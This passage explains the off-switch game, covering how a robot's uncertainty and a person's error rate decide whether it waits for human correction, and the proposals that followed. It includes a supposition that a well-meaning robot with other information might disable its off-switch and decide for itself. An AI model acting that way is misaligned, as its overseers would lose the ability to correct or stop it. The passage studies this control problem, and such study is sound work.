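$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and a correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's choice depends strongly on $U$. The second is what corrections would cost if they had nothing to do with $U$, like a power cut.

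"The Off-Switch Game" models a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The person allows an action of utility $U$ with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the robot's belief about $U$ has mean $\mu = 1$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The robot gains about 0.21 by waiting for the person's decision if $\sigma$ is 2, but loses about 0.23 if $\sigma$ is 0.5. The robot's uncertainty can therefore determine whether it should wait, even when the person and the average estimate are the same.

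Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because it would then have trouble choosing anything useful to propose. In the calculations, the robot achieved the most when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating its uncertainty did more harm when it had more actions to choose from. Designers would therefore have to get both the robot's uncertainty and its model of human error about right.

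In later work, the robot's behavior still depends on human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates preferences and the robot estimates the human's utilities from them. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but it isn't sufficient, as the nurse example shows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational.

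These results come from a mathematical model of a single decision, not from tests of a working robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in the model learns about $U$ only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself, all while trying to serve the person. Good intentions would therefore not be enough to keep it under control.

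*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes deriving an agent's objective from its world model. A good enough world model would contain a model of the person operating the system, including what that person would do in situations that never arise. A program would find this model of the operator, infer a utility function that explains the operator's behavior, and give that function to a planner. The paper implements only a very small example and lists serious doubts. Nobody knows how to find a person inside a neural network's world model, and the search might pick out a chess program instead, because a chess program has a simpler goal and pursues it more competently.

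The proposal uses a model of consequences to learn about a person's goals, but the designers still decide whose goals count and which explanations of behavior to favor. It covers only one operator, and the researchers expect that combining many people's preferences will not be too hard. The tax and voting experiments suggest it will be harder than that, because the best rule depended on how the designers combined what different people wanted.
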